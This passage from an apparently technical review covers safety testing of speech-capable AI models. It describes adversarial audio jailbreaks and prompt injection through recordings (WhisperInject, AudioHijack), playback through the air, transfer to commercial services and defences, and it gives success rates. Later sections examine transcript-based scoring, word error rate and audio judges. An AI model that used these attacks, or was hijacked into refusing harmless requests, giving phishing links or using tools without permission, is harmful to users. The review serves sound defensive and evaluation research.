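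*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents WhisperInject, a method that allows much more noise. It first gets the model to write a harmful answer in its own words. It then computes a perturbation that elicits this answer when added to a synthetic voice asking "How's the weather today?" The researchers had the weights of all five open models they tested. The table shows how the noise cap affected results for the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni on 23 AdvBench requests, along with STOI, a measure of intelligibility. StrongREJECT uses GPT-4o to grade whether an answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is.

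| Cap ε | STOI | Success by StrongREJECT | Success by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 87.0% | 91.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 65.2% | 82.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 82.6% | 91.3% |

In this range, a higher cap made the speech less intelligible without making the attack more successful. The dip at 0.3 is five requests when scored by StrongREJECT and two when scored by Llama Guard. Even the lowest cap is only 14 dB below the loudest possible level, so the table doesn't show how quiet the attack could be.

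Six listeners agreed that every clip sounded like "How's the weather today?" But the question they were given revealed which sentence to expect, and it didn't cover whether they noticed any noise. Their answers show that the sentence was recognisable, which is a much weaker result than showing that the perturbation was inaudible.

The success rates also depend heavily on the scorer. Averaged over models and both sets of requests, they range from about 58% with StrongREJECT to 78% with Llama Guard. For Phi-4-Multimodal on JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT gave 34%, while Llama Guard and a third classifier both gave 73%. The 34% figure is more believable because the first stage had found a clearly harmful answer for only 40% of those requests.

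Chen and colleagues' method, AudioHijack, avoids adding hiss by passing the recording through short filters that imitate the echo of a room, and optimising the filters instead of the individual samples. The altered speech had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 dB and a STOI of 0.92, compared with 10 dB and 0.77 for an ordinary perturbation with a cap on each sample. They compared the altered clips with a naturally echoing copy of the original, so these figures don't count the echo as a change. Someone who knew the original might notice the echo, but a user who received only the altered clip would have little reason to suspect it.

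### Sounds that work with many requests

A perturbation is called universal if it also works on inputs that the program didn't use to compute it. To find one, the program minimises the average objective over many examples.

Gupta and colleagues computed one-second bursts of noise to play before a recording. They computed each burst from four recordings and tested it on a fifth, where the attack success rate ranged from 20.0% to 36.7%. A burst computed from all five had a 40% success rate when played alone. Their perturbations had little effect on how well SALMONN answered 20 simple reasoning questions, so the attacks didn't work just by impairing the model's general ability. The judge was told to count factual errors and political opinions as toxic too, which may have inflated the success rates.

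Whisper's transcripts of the unrestricted perturbations often contained hateful sentences in the first person, although people heard only noise. With quiet perturbations, the transcripts matched the original speech, so a safety filter that checks only transcripts would miss these attacks.

AudioHijack is designed for attacks in which the user is the victim. The user asks an assistant to summarise a meeting or identify a song, but an attacker has already tampered with the recording, without knowing what the user would ask. Planting instructions in material that a model processes for someone else is called prompt injection. The attacker needs the weights of the model or of a closely related one.

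Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models. For each model and target text, they computed one perturbed 15-second clip using 100 sample instructions, then tried it with 100 new ones. They checked whether the exact target text appeared in the answer, and three language models judged whether the answer showed the intended behaviour. For attacks on tools such as email, the command also had to run with the right details. Average success rates for the six types of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%.

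SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker few ways to make fine adjustments. Audio tokens also block the gradient, because a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the choice of token unchanged. AudioHijack avoids this by computing the gradient with a smooth approximation of that choice, and it worked well on two other token-based models with vocabularies of more than 16,000.

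Longer recordings weakened the attack. With 15 seconds of altered audio, its success rate against the small model Gemma 3n fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%.

### From a file to a loudspeaker

A perturbation can reach the model exactly as computed if the audio is sent as a file. When the audio is played through the air, the loudspeaker and microphone boost some frequencies and weaken others, the room adds echoes and noise, and the recording may start at any moment. These changes can easily be larger than the perturbation.

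In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2-Audio's weights to compute clips of noise, containing no speech, that would make the model write a chosen short phrase, such as a command to delete calendar events. An attempt succeeded if the model wrote the exact phrase. When given to the model as files, the clips succeeded in all ten attempts in every setting, including with a cap of 0.01.

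When a laptop played the noise and a phone recorded it, a clip computed in the ordinary way never worked, even with a cap of 0.1. The researchers then randomly distorted the sound during the computation to favour perturbations that survive distortion. Time shifts were not enough, even with added noise. Combining time shifts with the removal of random frequency bands raised the success rate to 70%, and adding noise as well raised it to 100%.

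These percentages come from repeated answers to very few sounds. The model only wrote the commands, with no calendar connected, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out real safeguards such as password checks. The test shows that playback through the air can work, but not how often it would work across rooms, distances and devices.

Gupta and colleagues also re-recorded nine of their attacks with a phone in a quiet room, without preparing them for playback. The average success rate fell from 30.0% to 12.8%, and the quiet attack's rate fell from 56.7% to about 13%. Dingeto and colleagues describe a viral video that takes over devices near its viewers, but didn't test playback through the air.

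### Transfer to commercial services

Chen and colleagues sent perturbed clips to three models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral. They computed the clips for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini on the public versions of those models. For Voxtral Small, they used clips computed on Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The table shows how often the intended behaviour occurred, as a percentage.

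| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Gives false information | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Takes on another identity | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Uses a tool without permission | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The test used 50 clips for each behaviour, chosen only from those that had already worked on the local model, so a newly computed clip would succeed less often.

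According to Futurism, Microsoft responded that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that developers can add further protection in their applications, while Mistral didn't reply to a request for comment. Microsoft's point is fair, because the researchers defined the tools themselves and connected the model to the email account without a finished product in between. A confirmation step can help. The local Voxtral Mini often asked the user before sending an email, which limited a two-step attack on a calendar and email to a 59% success rate. But each developer has to add this protection, and it doesn't prevent false information or phishing links.

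Perturbations may not transfer at all between less closely related models. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction.

### Filters, detectors and where the perturbation acts

Most of the defences tested against AudioHijack had little effect. Warning Voxtral Mini about injected instructions, with examples, lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven points for most behaviours. Asking the model to check its own answers caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. Distorting the audio and looking for a change in the model's output was barely better than guessing at detecting attacks.

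A detector based on the model's attention did better. AudioHijack works partly by making the model give more weight to the recording than to the user's instruction, and the detector caught 93% of attacks by looking for this shift. When Chen and colleagues weakened that part of the attack, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success fell by no more than ten points. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so the company running the model would have to install it.

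Processing the audio can destroy a perturbation that the attacker didn't design to survive it. In the tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, changing the sampling rate by 20% made their re-recorded noise fail every time, though the original file still worked. Compression with a neural audio codec made both the recording and the original file fail in nearly every setting. An attacker who knew about the codec could include it in the optimisation, as the researchers had done with time shifts.

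Chen, Kim and colleagues examined which frequencies a perturbation computed against a particular model depends on. They used AdvWave-P, an existing white-box attack that adds a perturbation capped at 0.01 to spoken harmful requests. On 520 AdvBench requests, it raised the attack success rate against Qwen2-Audio from 0.8% to 76.7%. GPT-4o mini judged success from the text of the answers.

They split the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time, leaving the speech unchanged. The more energy a band had, the more its removal tended to reduce success (rank correlation 0.95), so the drop to 5.4% without the highest band may reflect that band's energy rather than its frequency. When they redrew the bands to contain equal energy, removing any one of them cut success to between 7% and 16%. When they used 16 narrower bands, removing one just below 8 kHz caused the largest drop,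 but without a matched control they couldn't tell whether its frequency was the reason.

The perturbation therefore breaks easily once computed, but it doesn't seem to depend on one particular part of the spectrum. In a trial with 20 requests, perturbations computed using only a random half of the time-frequency cells still succeeded 86% of the time on average. A filter that removes one band might stop an existing clip but not an attacker who computes a new one for the filtered system. A real filter would also remove part of the speech, which the audit didn't test.

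It was less clear which layers of the network mattered most. Removing a band was more likely to break the attack when it caused a larger change in Qwen2-Audio's internal states. After adjusting for energy, the coefficient for this relationship rose from 0.63 where the audio enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30. This correlation doesn't show that the attack happens in the late layers. When the researchers copied internal states from successful attacks into failed ones, one layer at a time, the attack returned only near the layer where the audio enters. That test covered 12 requests and couldn't detect an effect that builds up over several layers.

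The audit also shows why testers should run each finished clip again before scoring it. Attacks computed with caps of 0.005 and 0.02 succeeded 84% and 76% of the time during optimisation, but only 32% and 40% in a fresh run. Chen, Kim and colleagues didn't find the cause.

### Computed and random changes compared

Random transformations need only black-box access, so testers can use them on a finished product with all its filters in place, as an outside attacker would. Computed perturbations show what an attacker with a copy of the model could do, which matters most to anyone who releases weights or builds on a public model. They come closer to the worst case than random transformations do, but a failed search doesn't prove that no perturbation would work.

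A model's resistance to random noise is a poor guide to its resistance to computed noise. Sadasivan and colleagues added both kinds to 2,000 speech clips and compared Qwen2-Audio's transcripts with those it produced from clean audio. With the noise capped at 0.1, the word error rate was 21% for random noise and 55% for noise computed to disrupt the audio encoder. At 0.01, the rates were 21% and 28%. Similarly, ordinary reverberation barely changed success rates in Hughes and colleagues' sweeps, while AudioHijack used computed echoes to control models' answers.

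The success rates of the two kinds of test often measure different things. Best-of-N sampling tests whether a model keeps refusing a harmful request, while AudioHijack tests whether a recording can take control of the model's answer to a harmless one. AudioHijack's 96% therefore can't be ranked against the 71% that Best-of-N reached on GPT-4o Realtime. Exact matching also makes false alarms very unlikely, since a model would rarely write the attacker's chosen sentence by accident. WhisperInject and AdvWave-P need a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect their success rates.

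These studies provide little evidence about closed models such as GPT-Live or Gemini. The perturbations worked on models with public weights, or on services closely related to a public model. The results for Voxtral Small suggest that a closed product could be vulnerable if it uses a public audio encoder, but nobody in these studies tested such a product with a language model unrelated to the attacker's copy. The developers of closed models have the weights and could run the white-box tests themselves.

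## Scoring a spoken answer from its transcript

To score a model's reply to an altered request, most studies use a text judge, a language model that evaluates the words of the reply. When the reply is spoken, the tester can give the judge the text that many speech-to-speech models return with their audio, or a transcript made by running a speech recogniser on the audio.

Both the model's own text and a speech recogniser's transcript can differ from what a listener would hear. Suppose a model answers the candle-wax question with the text "Don't pour boiling water on the table", but the voice skips "Don't". A judge that scores the model's text will approve the answer, although the user heard the opposite advice. A recogniser's transcript may reveal the omission, but the recogniser may also drop a "don't" that the voice pronounced clearly. It could also hide the error by filling in the missing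 word from context.

Interruptions also cause a mismatch between the model's text and the recording. If a safeguard stops the voice partway through an answer, the text may include words that never played, while a transcript of the recording ends when the audio stops.

### What studies have chosen

Hughes and colleagues scored the text that GPT-4o Realtime returned with its speech. They made up to 7,200 tries at each of 159 requests, so transcribing the speech could have meant processing more than a million recordings. Their 71% success rate is therefore based on what the model wrote, which may sometimes have differed from what it said.

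In *C³*, Ma, Tao and Guo (2025) gave ten speech-to-speech models 1,079 items in English and Chinese that tested, for example, whether a model could resolve an ambiguous sentence. They scored the text that the models returned with their speech, except for Moshi, which returned no text, so they transcribed its speech with Whisper. When the task was to say something with the right pauses or intonation, three people listened to the answers and voted.

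Two text judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored everything else, and their verdicts had a correlation above 0.87 with human verdicts. But Ma and colleagues checked this only on answers from GPT-4o's audio version, which supplies its own text, so they didn't test how well the judges score Whisper's transcripts. Moshi came last in English with 11.9% of answers correct, compared with 23.7% for the next-lowest model. Transcription errors may explain some of that gap, but probably not much.

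A third approach is to score the text and the audio separately. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 models on a benchmark of over 40,000 samples, mostly in Chinese. It scored the text by matching it against accepted answers or by having GPT-4o grade it. For the audio, it measured the sound quality, the emotion in the voice and how closely the speech matched the text (based on word error rate).

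### Word error rate

To compute a word error rate, software aligns the transcript with the words spoken in the way that gives the fewest errors. It then divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors but don't increase the number of words spoken.

The measure gives every word the same weight, whatever it contributes to the meaning. Here are three possible transcripts of the seven-word answer "I will not share the account number":

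| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will share the account number | 1 missing | 14% | Reversed |
| I will not share that account number | 1 wrong | 14% | Nearly the same |
| I won't share the account number | 1 wrong, 1 missing | 29% | The same |

The third transcript has the highest error rate, but its differences don't change the meaning. Many programs avoid counting such differences by expanding contractions and standardising numbers before comparing the texts. If the first error occurred in a 100-word answer, the word error rate would be only 1%, but the transcript would still mean the opposite of what the model said.

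If the recogniser turns "I can't help with that" into "I can help with that", the effect on the results depends on the judge. A program that checks for refusal phrases may count the answer as a successful attack. A judge that checks for harmful content will probably still mark the answer as safe, because it contains nothing harmful. This second judge is more likely to miss a harmful answer when the recogniser garbles the one term that made it dangerous. Recognition errors therefore tend to raise the attack success rate with the first kind of judge and lower it with the second. They can also hide refusals of harmless requests, which lowers the benign refusal rate.

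Transcription errors matter most when they differ between the conditions being compared. An angry request may get a faster or more emotional reply than a neutral one, and the speech recogniser may make more mistakes on that reply. The measured attack success rate would then change even if the model gave the same answer in both cases. A tester can check for this by measuring the recogniser's error rate on a sample of answers from each condition.

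### How often the speech and the text disagree

Li and colleagues measured how consistently each model's speech matched its text. They transcribed the speech with a recogniser, compared the transcript with the text as the reference, and subtracted the word error rate (character error rate for Chinese) from 100%. Ten of the 12 models scored between 91.3% and 98.8%, including GPT-4o's audio version at 98.1% and Qwen3-Omni at 97.9%. SpeechGPT-2.0-preview scored 83.3% and MiMo-Audio scored 31.6%.

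These scores combine the model's mistakes with the speech recogniser's, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The two least consistent models, MiMo-Audio and SpeechGPT-2.0-preview, also had the worst sound quality. They scored 1.8 and 2.5 on an automatic scale, while the others scored 3.2 to 3.5. Poor sound makes recognition harder, so part of the mismatch may exist only in the transcripts. Either way, MiMo-Audio's users heard something much worse than its text. Yet it had the highest safety and morality score of all 12 models, 99.4%, because that score was based on the text.

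An average of 98% could mean that most answers contain a harmless slip, or that one answer in 50 is completely different from its text. Only the second pattern would threaten a safety result. A tester can tell them apart by having the judge score both the model's text and the transcript, then listening to the answers whose verdicts differ. If the verdicts differ on 20 of 1,000 answers, only those 20 recordings need a listener. The check misses errors that leave the two texts the same, for example when the voice skips a word and the recogniser restores it.

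### Invented words and unfamiliar accents

Recognisers sometimes produce words that nobody spoke. Whisper's decoder predicts each word partly from the words before it, so it can transcribe silence or noise as a fluent sentence. Newer systems still have this weakness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the model card for transcription models that Google released in August, lists hallucinations (invented output) as a possible limitation but gives no rate. Whisper's hateful sentences in response to Gupta and colleagues' computed noise were an extreme case, and ordinary background noise should cause such errors far less often.

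In a safety test, text invented by the recogniser is most likely to matter when the model says nothing. Word error rate is divided by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a silent reply. If the recogniser fills the silence with a polite sentence, the judge will score an answer the model never gave. Testers can prevent this by measuring the loudness of each recording first and reporting silence as a separate outcome. As a second check, they can use Whisper's estimate of the probability that a segment contains no speech.

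Accents should cause fewer transcription errors in answers than in requests, because most products answer in a few preset voices. But OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that testers sometimes heard the model speak languages other than English with a non-native accent. Recognition of such answers could be uneven, as Wang and colleagues found when they filtered accented requests with Whisper. Recognisers that detect the language automatically may also guess it wrong, which can spoil the whole transcript. Google DeepMind warns that language detection in its live translation model can struggle with non-native accents.

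### How transcripts change a judge's scores

A low word error rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will score the transcript as it would the correct text. Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested this directly in their ICML paper *LALM-as-a-Judge*. "LALM" stands for large audio-language model, another term for a speech-capable model.

The dataset began as 100 harmless synthetic conversations of 3 to 10 turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn to make it unsafe, in one of eight categories, such as harassment or deception, and at one of five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser then read the new turn in the original speaker's voice. Repeating this for every turn, category and level produced 24,000 dialogues, each with a single altered turn. Five people rated a sample of 160 dialogues. On average, they recognised 97% of the unsafe ones but also marked 15% of the harmless ones as unsafe.

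Each judge gave every dialogue a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If s₀ is the average score of the harmless conversations and sᵢ the average at severity i, the drop at that severity is

$$\Delta_i = s_0 - s_i$$

Sensitivity is the smallest of the five drops:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,5\}} \Delta_i$$

A negative value means that, at one or more levels, the judge rated unsafe dialogues as safer than harmless ones on average. The second measure is the share of the ten possible pairs of levels in which the more severe level has the larger drop:

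$$\text{severity ordering} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{1 \le i < j \le 5} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_j > \Delta_i\}$$

Here **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ivry and Watanabe call this "specificity", which elsewhere usually means the share of harmless items that a test correctly passes. If the drops from mildest to most severe were 0.20, 0.15, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, sensitivity would be 0.15, and severity ordering would be 0.9 because only the first two levels are in the wrong order.

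The paper reports two runs. The corpus-wide run compared the text model Llama 3.1 8B with three speech-capable judges: Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and MERaLiON. The expanded run added Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. Values from the two runs can't be mixed, because the same judge often scored very differently in each. For example, when given both audio and a correct transcript, Qwen2-Audio had a sensitivity of 0.231 in the corpus-wide run and −0.114 in the expanded one.

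In the corpus-wide run, Whisper's large version had a word error rate of 1.45% on the harmless turns and 1.95% on the unsafe ones, compared with 3.01% and 5.27% for the smaller base version. Llama's sensitivity was 0.457 when it scored the correct text, 0.282 with the large version's transcripts, and 0.288 with the base version's. Severity ordering hardly changed, at 0.941 for the correct text, 0.924 for the large version's transcripts, and 0.918 for the base version's.

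A fall of this size can change whether a dialogue is flagged. Suppose harmless conversations score 0.80 on average and the tester flags anything below 0.50. The average unsafe dialogue at the hardest level to detect would score 0.34 with the correct text and be flagged, but would score 0.52 with Whisper's transcript and be missed. The hardest level is usually the mildest, which the instructions to GPT-4o describe as "barely noticeable" negativity, so the result doesn't show that Llama began to miss open threats.

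### Whether a few lost words explain the fall

Ivry and Watanabe attribute the fall to how few words make a dialogue unsafe. If the recogniser gets one of them wrong, the transcript no longer contains the evidence for a lower score. Dialogues whose key words are transcribed correctly still receive low scores in roughly the right order, which would explain why severity ordering stayed high.

This probably happens in some dialogues, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. If errors were spread evenly, a word error rate of 1.95% would put at least one error in about a third of 20-word turns. Even if each of those errors removed all the evidence, sensitivity would drop by less than the 38% Ivry and Watanabe measured. Longer turns would contain more errors, but most of those would fall on unimportant words. The base version of Whisper also made 2.7 times as many errors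 on the unsafe turns as the large version, yet Llama's sensitivity was about the same with both.

Some judges did better with Whisper's transcripts in the expanded run, which raises further doubts. The table gives values for the correct text, the large version of Whisper and the base version, in that order. The first row is from the corpus-wide run and the others are from the expanded run.

| Judge | Input | Sensitivity | Severity ordering |
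|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 0.457 / 0.282 / 0.288 | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 0.080 / 0.015 / −0.009 | 1.0 / 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text and audio | 0.067 / 0.015 / not given | 1.0 / 0.8 / not given |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text | 0.029 / 0.037 / 0.020 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text and audio | 0.090 / 0.127 / 0.143 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
| MiniCPM-o | Text | −0.127 / 0.226 / 0.213 | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.8 |

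With the correct text, MiniCPM-o rated some unsafe dialogues as safer than harmless ones and put every pair of severity levels in the wrong order. With Whisper's text, it detected unsafe dialogues and ordered nearly all the levels correctly. Losing key words can't explain this improvement, so something else about the transcripts must have changed how the model scored, perhaps their punctuation or the way they separated the speakers' turns. Ivry and Watanabe note that word error rate doesn't capture changes in turn structure, and conclude that a transcript's effect depends on the judge.

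The same kind of change could have affected Llama. Sensitivity is a difference from the harmless baseline, so it also falls if the judge becomes more suspicious of harmless conversations or uses a narrower range of scores. Ivry and Watanabe tried five prompts for each judge and used cross-validation to pick the one with the highest sensitivity. For Llama, this was a basic prompt with the correct text and a different prompt with Whisper's transcripts. The switch doesn't explain the fall in Llama's sensitivity, because keeping the basic prompt would probably have made the fall at least as large. But it does suggest that the transcripts changed the evidence by more than a few words.

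Whichever explanation is right, the recogniser with the lowest word error rate may not give the most accurate verdicts. A safer way to choose is to take answers whose exact words are known, score both the correct text and each recogniser's transcript with the intended judge, and count how many verdicts change.

The unsafe turns also had more recognition errors than the harmless ones, and turns about self-harm had nearly twice the error rate of those about hate (2.83% against 1.53% with the large version). Resynthesising harmless turns raised the error rate by less than 0.1 points, so the synthesiser isn't the cause. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the vocabulary is harder to recognise. GPT-4o also gave the rewritten turns new emotions, such as anxiety and frustration, which the synthesiser received along with the words, so emotional delivery could have contributed too. The experiment didn't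 separate the effects of vocabulary and delivery.

### Judging from audio instead of text

Letting a judge hear the dialogue removes the need for a recogniser, but it didn't reliably give better scores. In the corpus-wide run, no speech-capable judge came close to the sensitivity Llama reached when given the correct text. Audio Flamingo 3's sensitivity was 0.280 with text and audio, about the same with text alone, and only 0.154 with audio alone. MERaLiON was most sensitive with audio alone, at 0.229. For Qwen2-Audio, adding audio to the text barely changed sensitivity but raised severity ordering from 0.667 to 0.800.

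These comparisons make text look better than it would in a real test, which has only the recogniser's transcript. With Whisper's text, Llama scored 0.282, level with Audio Flamingo's best result using correct text. Audio also helped in particular categories, such as dialogues containing hate, where average severity ordering rose from about 0.54 with text alone to 0.71 with text and audio. Another weakness of Llama was that its sensitivity changed by 0.31 on average when the unsafe turn came last instead of first.

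A judge that does better with audio might just be recognising the words more accurately than Whisper does. To find out whether the judges also responded to the delivery, Ivry and Watanabe compared versions of the speech that had the same words but different prosody (rhythm, pitch and emphasis). They repeated the comparison after cutting the audio into 160-millisecond pieces and reversing each one, which makes the words unrecognisable but roughly preserves the timing and the rise and fall in loudness.

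Any effect that remains after this treatment can't depend on the words. The effect on MERaLiON's sensitivity grew from −0.055 with clear speech to −0.088 with reversed pieces. Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity barely changed in either case, but the effect on its severity ordering persisted, at −0.087 with clear speech and −0.076 with reversed pieces. For Audio Flamingo, both effects were close to zero, at most 0.015. Some judges therefore react to how people speak, but the negative signs mean that the delivery made their scores worse in these cases. Llama showed no effect because it received only text.

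The benchmark's judges rate remarks in conversations between two speakers, whereas a jailbreak test measures whether a model complied with a request. A typical refusal includes an apology, a "can't" and an offer of something else, so one wrong word in the transcript should seldom reverse the verdict. But all of the benchmark's speech is synthetic and in English, and real recordings with hesitations, overlapping voices and noise would produce worse transcripts.

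### What laboratories report

For GPT-4o's system card, published in August 2024, OpenAI converted existing text tests to speech with its own synthesiser. It scored only the words of the answers, except where the sound itself mattered, as when checking whether the model had imitated the user's voice. For disallowed content, a rule-based classifier scored transcripts of the spoken answers. It rated 93% of them as not unsafe, compared with 95% when the model was tested in text. The share without an unnecessary refusal was 82% for audio and 81% for text. OpenAI took this as strong evidence that refusals carry over from text to speech. That seems right, but speech recognition errors could create or hide gaps of one or two points.

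The card also acknowledges that transcripts miss background noises, sound effects and changes of voice. OpenAI therefore built a separate classifier to detect departures from the approved voices. In internal tests, it caught every meaningful departure, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. In the finished product, a moderation model also checked transcripts of the user's speech and the model's, and could block the answer. A recognition error could thus affect the safeguard as well as the published score.

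The published methods are less clear for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers the first version of GPT-Live. One set of tests uses difficult recordings from users who agreed to share them. OpenAI transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response for safety. This description does not specify whether the model receives the recording or only the transcript, or whether the evaluator scores the model's text, a transcript of its speech or the audio itself. A second set uses synthetic speech, and the card makes clear that the model receives audio in those tests.

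Most of the improvements in the second set are too large for transcription errors to explain. For illicit behaviour, the share of safe answers rose from 63% with the previous voice model to 97% with GPT-Live-1. For mental health, it rose from 57% to 84%. On users' recordings, several changes were only one or two percentage points, such as 96% to 97% for sexual content, so the source of the text could affect those comparisons.

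When GPT-Live's safeguards detect a problem, they can play a spoken safety message or display support resources as text. A transcript of the call would include the spoken message but not the written resources, and the model's own text might contain neither. To score what the user received, a tester would have to record the whole session, including the screen.

Google publishes less about its voice models. Google DeepMind's March model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), lists automated and human safety evaluations but gives no safety results or method for scoring speech. Google has since released Gemini 3.8 Live, on 15 September according to Blake's *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (2026).

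## Tone and other information a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript of an answer leaves out how it was spoken. The sentences below are harmless as text but unacceptable when spoken in certain ways.

| Words of the answer | Acceptable delivery | Unacceptable delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" | Polite | A sing-song imitation of the user |
| "Scrape the wax off with a plastic card" | Brisk, to someone tidying up after a party | Equally brisk, to someone crying over a late mother's table |
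| "I have your address here" | Friendly, confirming a delivery | Low and slow, like a threat |
| "Don't wait until it hardens" | A pause after "Don't", so the advice is to wait | No pause, so the advice is to start at once |
| "I wouldn't use boiling water on that table" | Even stress | Heavy stress on "that", as if other tables were safe |
| "Great idea, put the iron straight on the wood" | Obvious sarcasm | A sincere recommendation |

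A judge that reads only the transcript has to give both deliveries of a sentence the same verdict, unless the punctuation marks the pause. It would probably pass both refusals and fail both remarks about the iron, so leaving out the tone can hide a fault or make a joke look like one.

A recording can also contain sounds that aren't words. A laugh before "I'm sorry about your table" makes the sympathy sound like ridicule. A model's voice can drift during a reply until it copies the user's. A model that generates sound could also add applause or a siren, which most transcripts would omit.

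### Harmful tone, unsuited tone and poor sound

It helps to separate three faults. A harmful tone, such as mockery or menace, would be wrong for any user. A tone unsuited to the user, such as a brisk voice answering someone in tears, is fine in general but wrong for that person. Poor audio quality, including crackle, stutters and robotic speech, can annoy a user without conveying any attitude.

Each fault in a spoken answer requires different evidence. A listener can usually recognise mockery from the answer alone, but must also hear the user to tell that a brisk voice is unsuitable. Software can estimate sound quality without analysing what anyone said, as in the *TELEVAL* benchmark.

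If a tester combines all three in one score, a poor synthesiser that makes every answer sound flat may lead the judge to mark them all as cold. This could hide a real difference between the replies to angry and calm callers.

Replies in an unsuitable tone seem to be common. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) includes a manual review of Gemini Audio's answers to 190 Chinese tasks that required adapting to a situation. The model failed 67 of them, and 29 of those failures (43.3%) came from ignoring cues in the user's voice. The others included stock replies and misread intentions. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when a child's voice should have changed the answer, but here the usual result is an awkward conversation rather than a dangerous one.

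### Describing the sound in words

One way to repair the transcript is to describe the sound and give the description to a text judge. For the candle-wax answer, the judge would receive both transcripts, a note that the user is "tearful and halting", and another that the reply is "bright and brisk". The score is then

$$\text{score} = J(c_u, s_u, c_a, s_a, r)$$

where J is the text judge, c_u and c_a are the words of the user and the answer, s_u and s_a describe how each of them sounded, and r is the scoring guideline.

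The method splits a hard task into two easier ones. Text models are trained on a lot of writing about which tones suit which situations, so they may be good judges once they are given descriptions of the voices. But the judge can use only what is in those descriptions. If s_a is "calm" but the voice was sneering, the judge can't detect the error.

### Hand-written tags in MTalk-Bench

The best-known evidence for this method comes from *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tested speech-to-speech models on 270 multi-turn conversations, divided equally between tasks about words, tone and background sound. People listened to the answers and scored them both by marking seven to nine yes-or-no criteria for each answer (the checklist method) and by picking the better of two answers (the pairwise method). Language models then scored the answers in the same two ways, using either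 the audio or transcripts with added tags such as "[laughs]".

Du and colleagues report correlations with human judgments of 0.88 to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4 reading tagged transcripts, and 0.10 and 0.04 for GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.5 Pro hearing audio. These figures aren't comparable, because the high ones are checklist results for all three kinds of task, while the low ones are pairwise results for background sound alone. The table compares the two models that judged both audio and tagged transcripts. Each cell gives the correlation from audio, then from tagged text.

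| Judge and task | Checklist, audio / text | Pairwise, audio / text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, words | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tone | 0.44 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, background | 0.74 / 0.87 | 0.04 / 0.52 |
| GPT-4o Realtime, words | 0.82 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4o Realtime, tone | 0.43 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.59 |
| GPT-4o Realtime, background | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.41 |

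For tone, tagged text nearly doubled the correlation with the checklist but made little difference in pairwise comparisons. Across all judges, pairwise correlations were 0.56 to 0.70 from audio and 0.41 to 0.59 from text, so the audio judges did at least as well as the text judges.

The correlations are also less precise than they look, because they compare rankings of whole systems, not verdicts on single answers. The main human ranking has only eleven entries (ten models and a set of answers recorded by people), so a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with anything from about 0 to 0.88. Two judges could also agree on the ranking but disagree about many individual answers, and that disagreement matters more to a tester who has to classify each answer.

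It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the tags, because the comparison doesn't include a transcript without them. Gemini's agreement also rose on the tasks about words, where tags should hardly matter, so it may handle text better than audio. The checklist for tone also includes general criteria, such as grammar and relevance, that a text judge can score without any information about the voice.

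Two human annotators added the tags that Du and colleagues describe to the scripts of the test conversations, a third resolved disagreements, and speakers then recorded the lines to match. The tags mainly describe the user's side, such as an anxious tone or a slow pace. It is unclear what information the judge had about how the models' voices sounded. Without tags for the answers, it could assess whether the words suited an anxious user but not whether the voice did. That would be a serious gap in the 37 of 90 tone tasks that test whether the model can speak in a particular way, such as slowly and clearly.

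The study therefore suggests that a text judge can make good use of a correct description. It doesn't show that software can write one.

### An automatic version in ParaS2S

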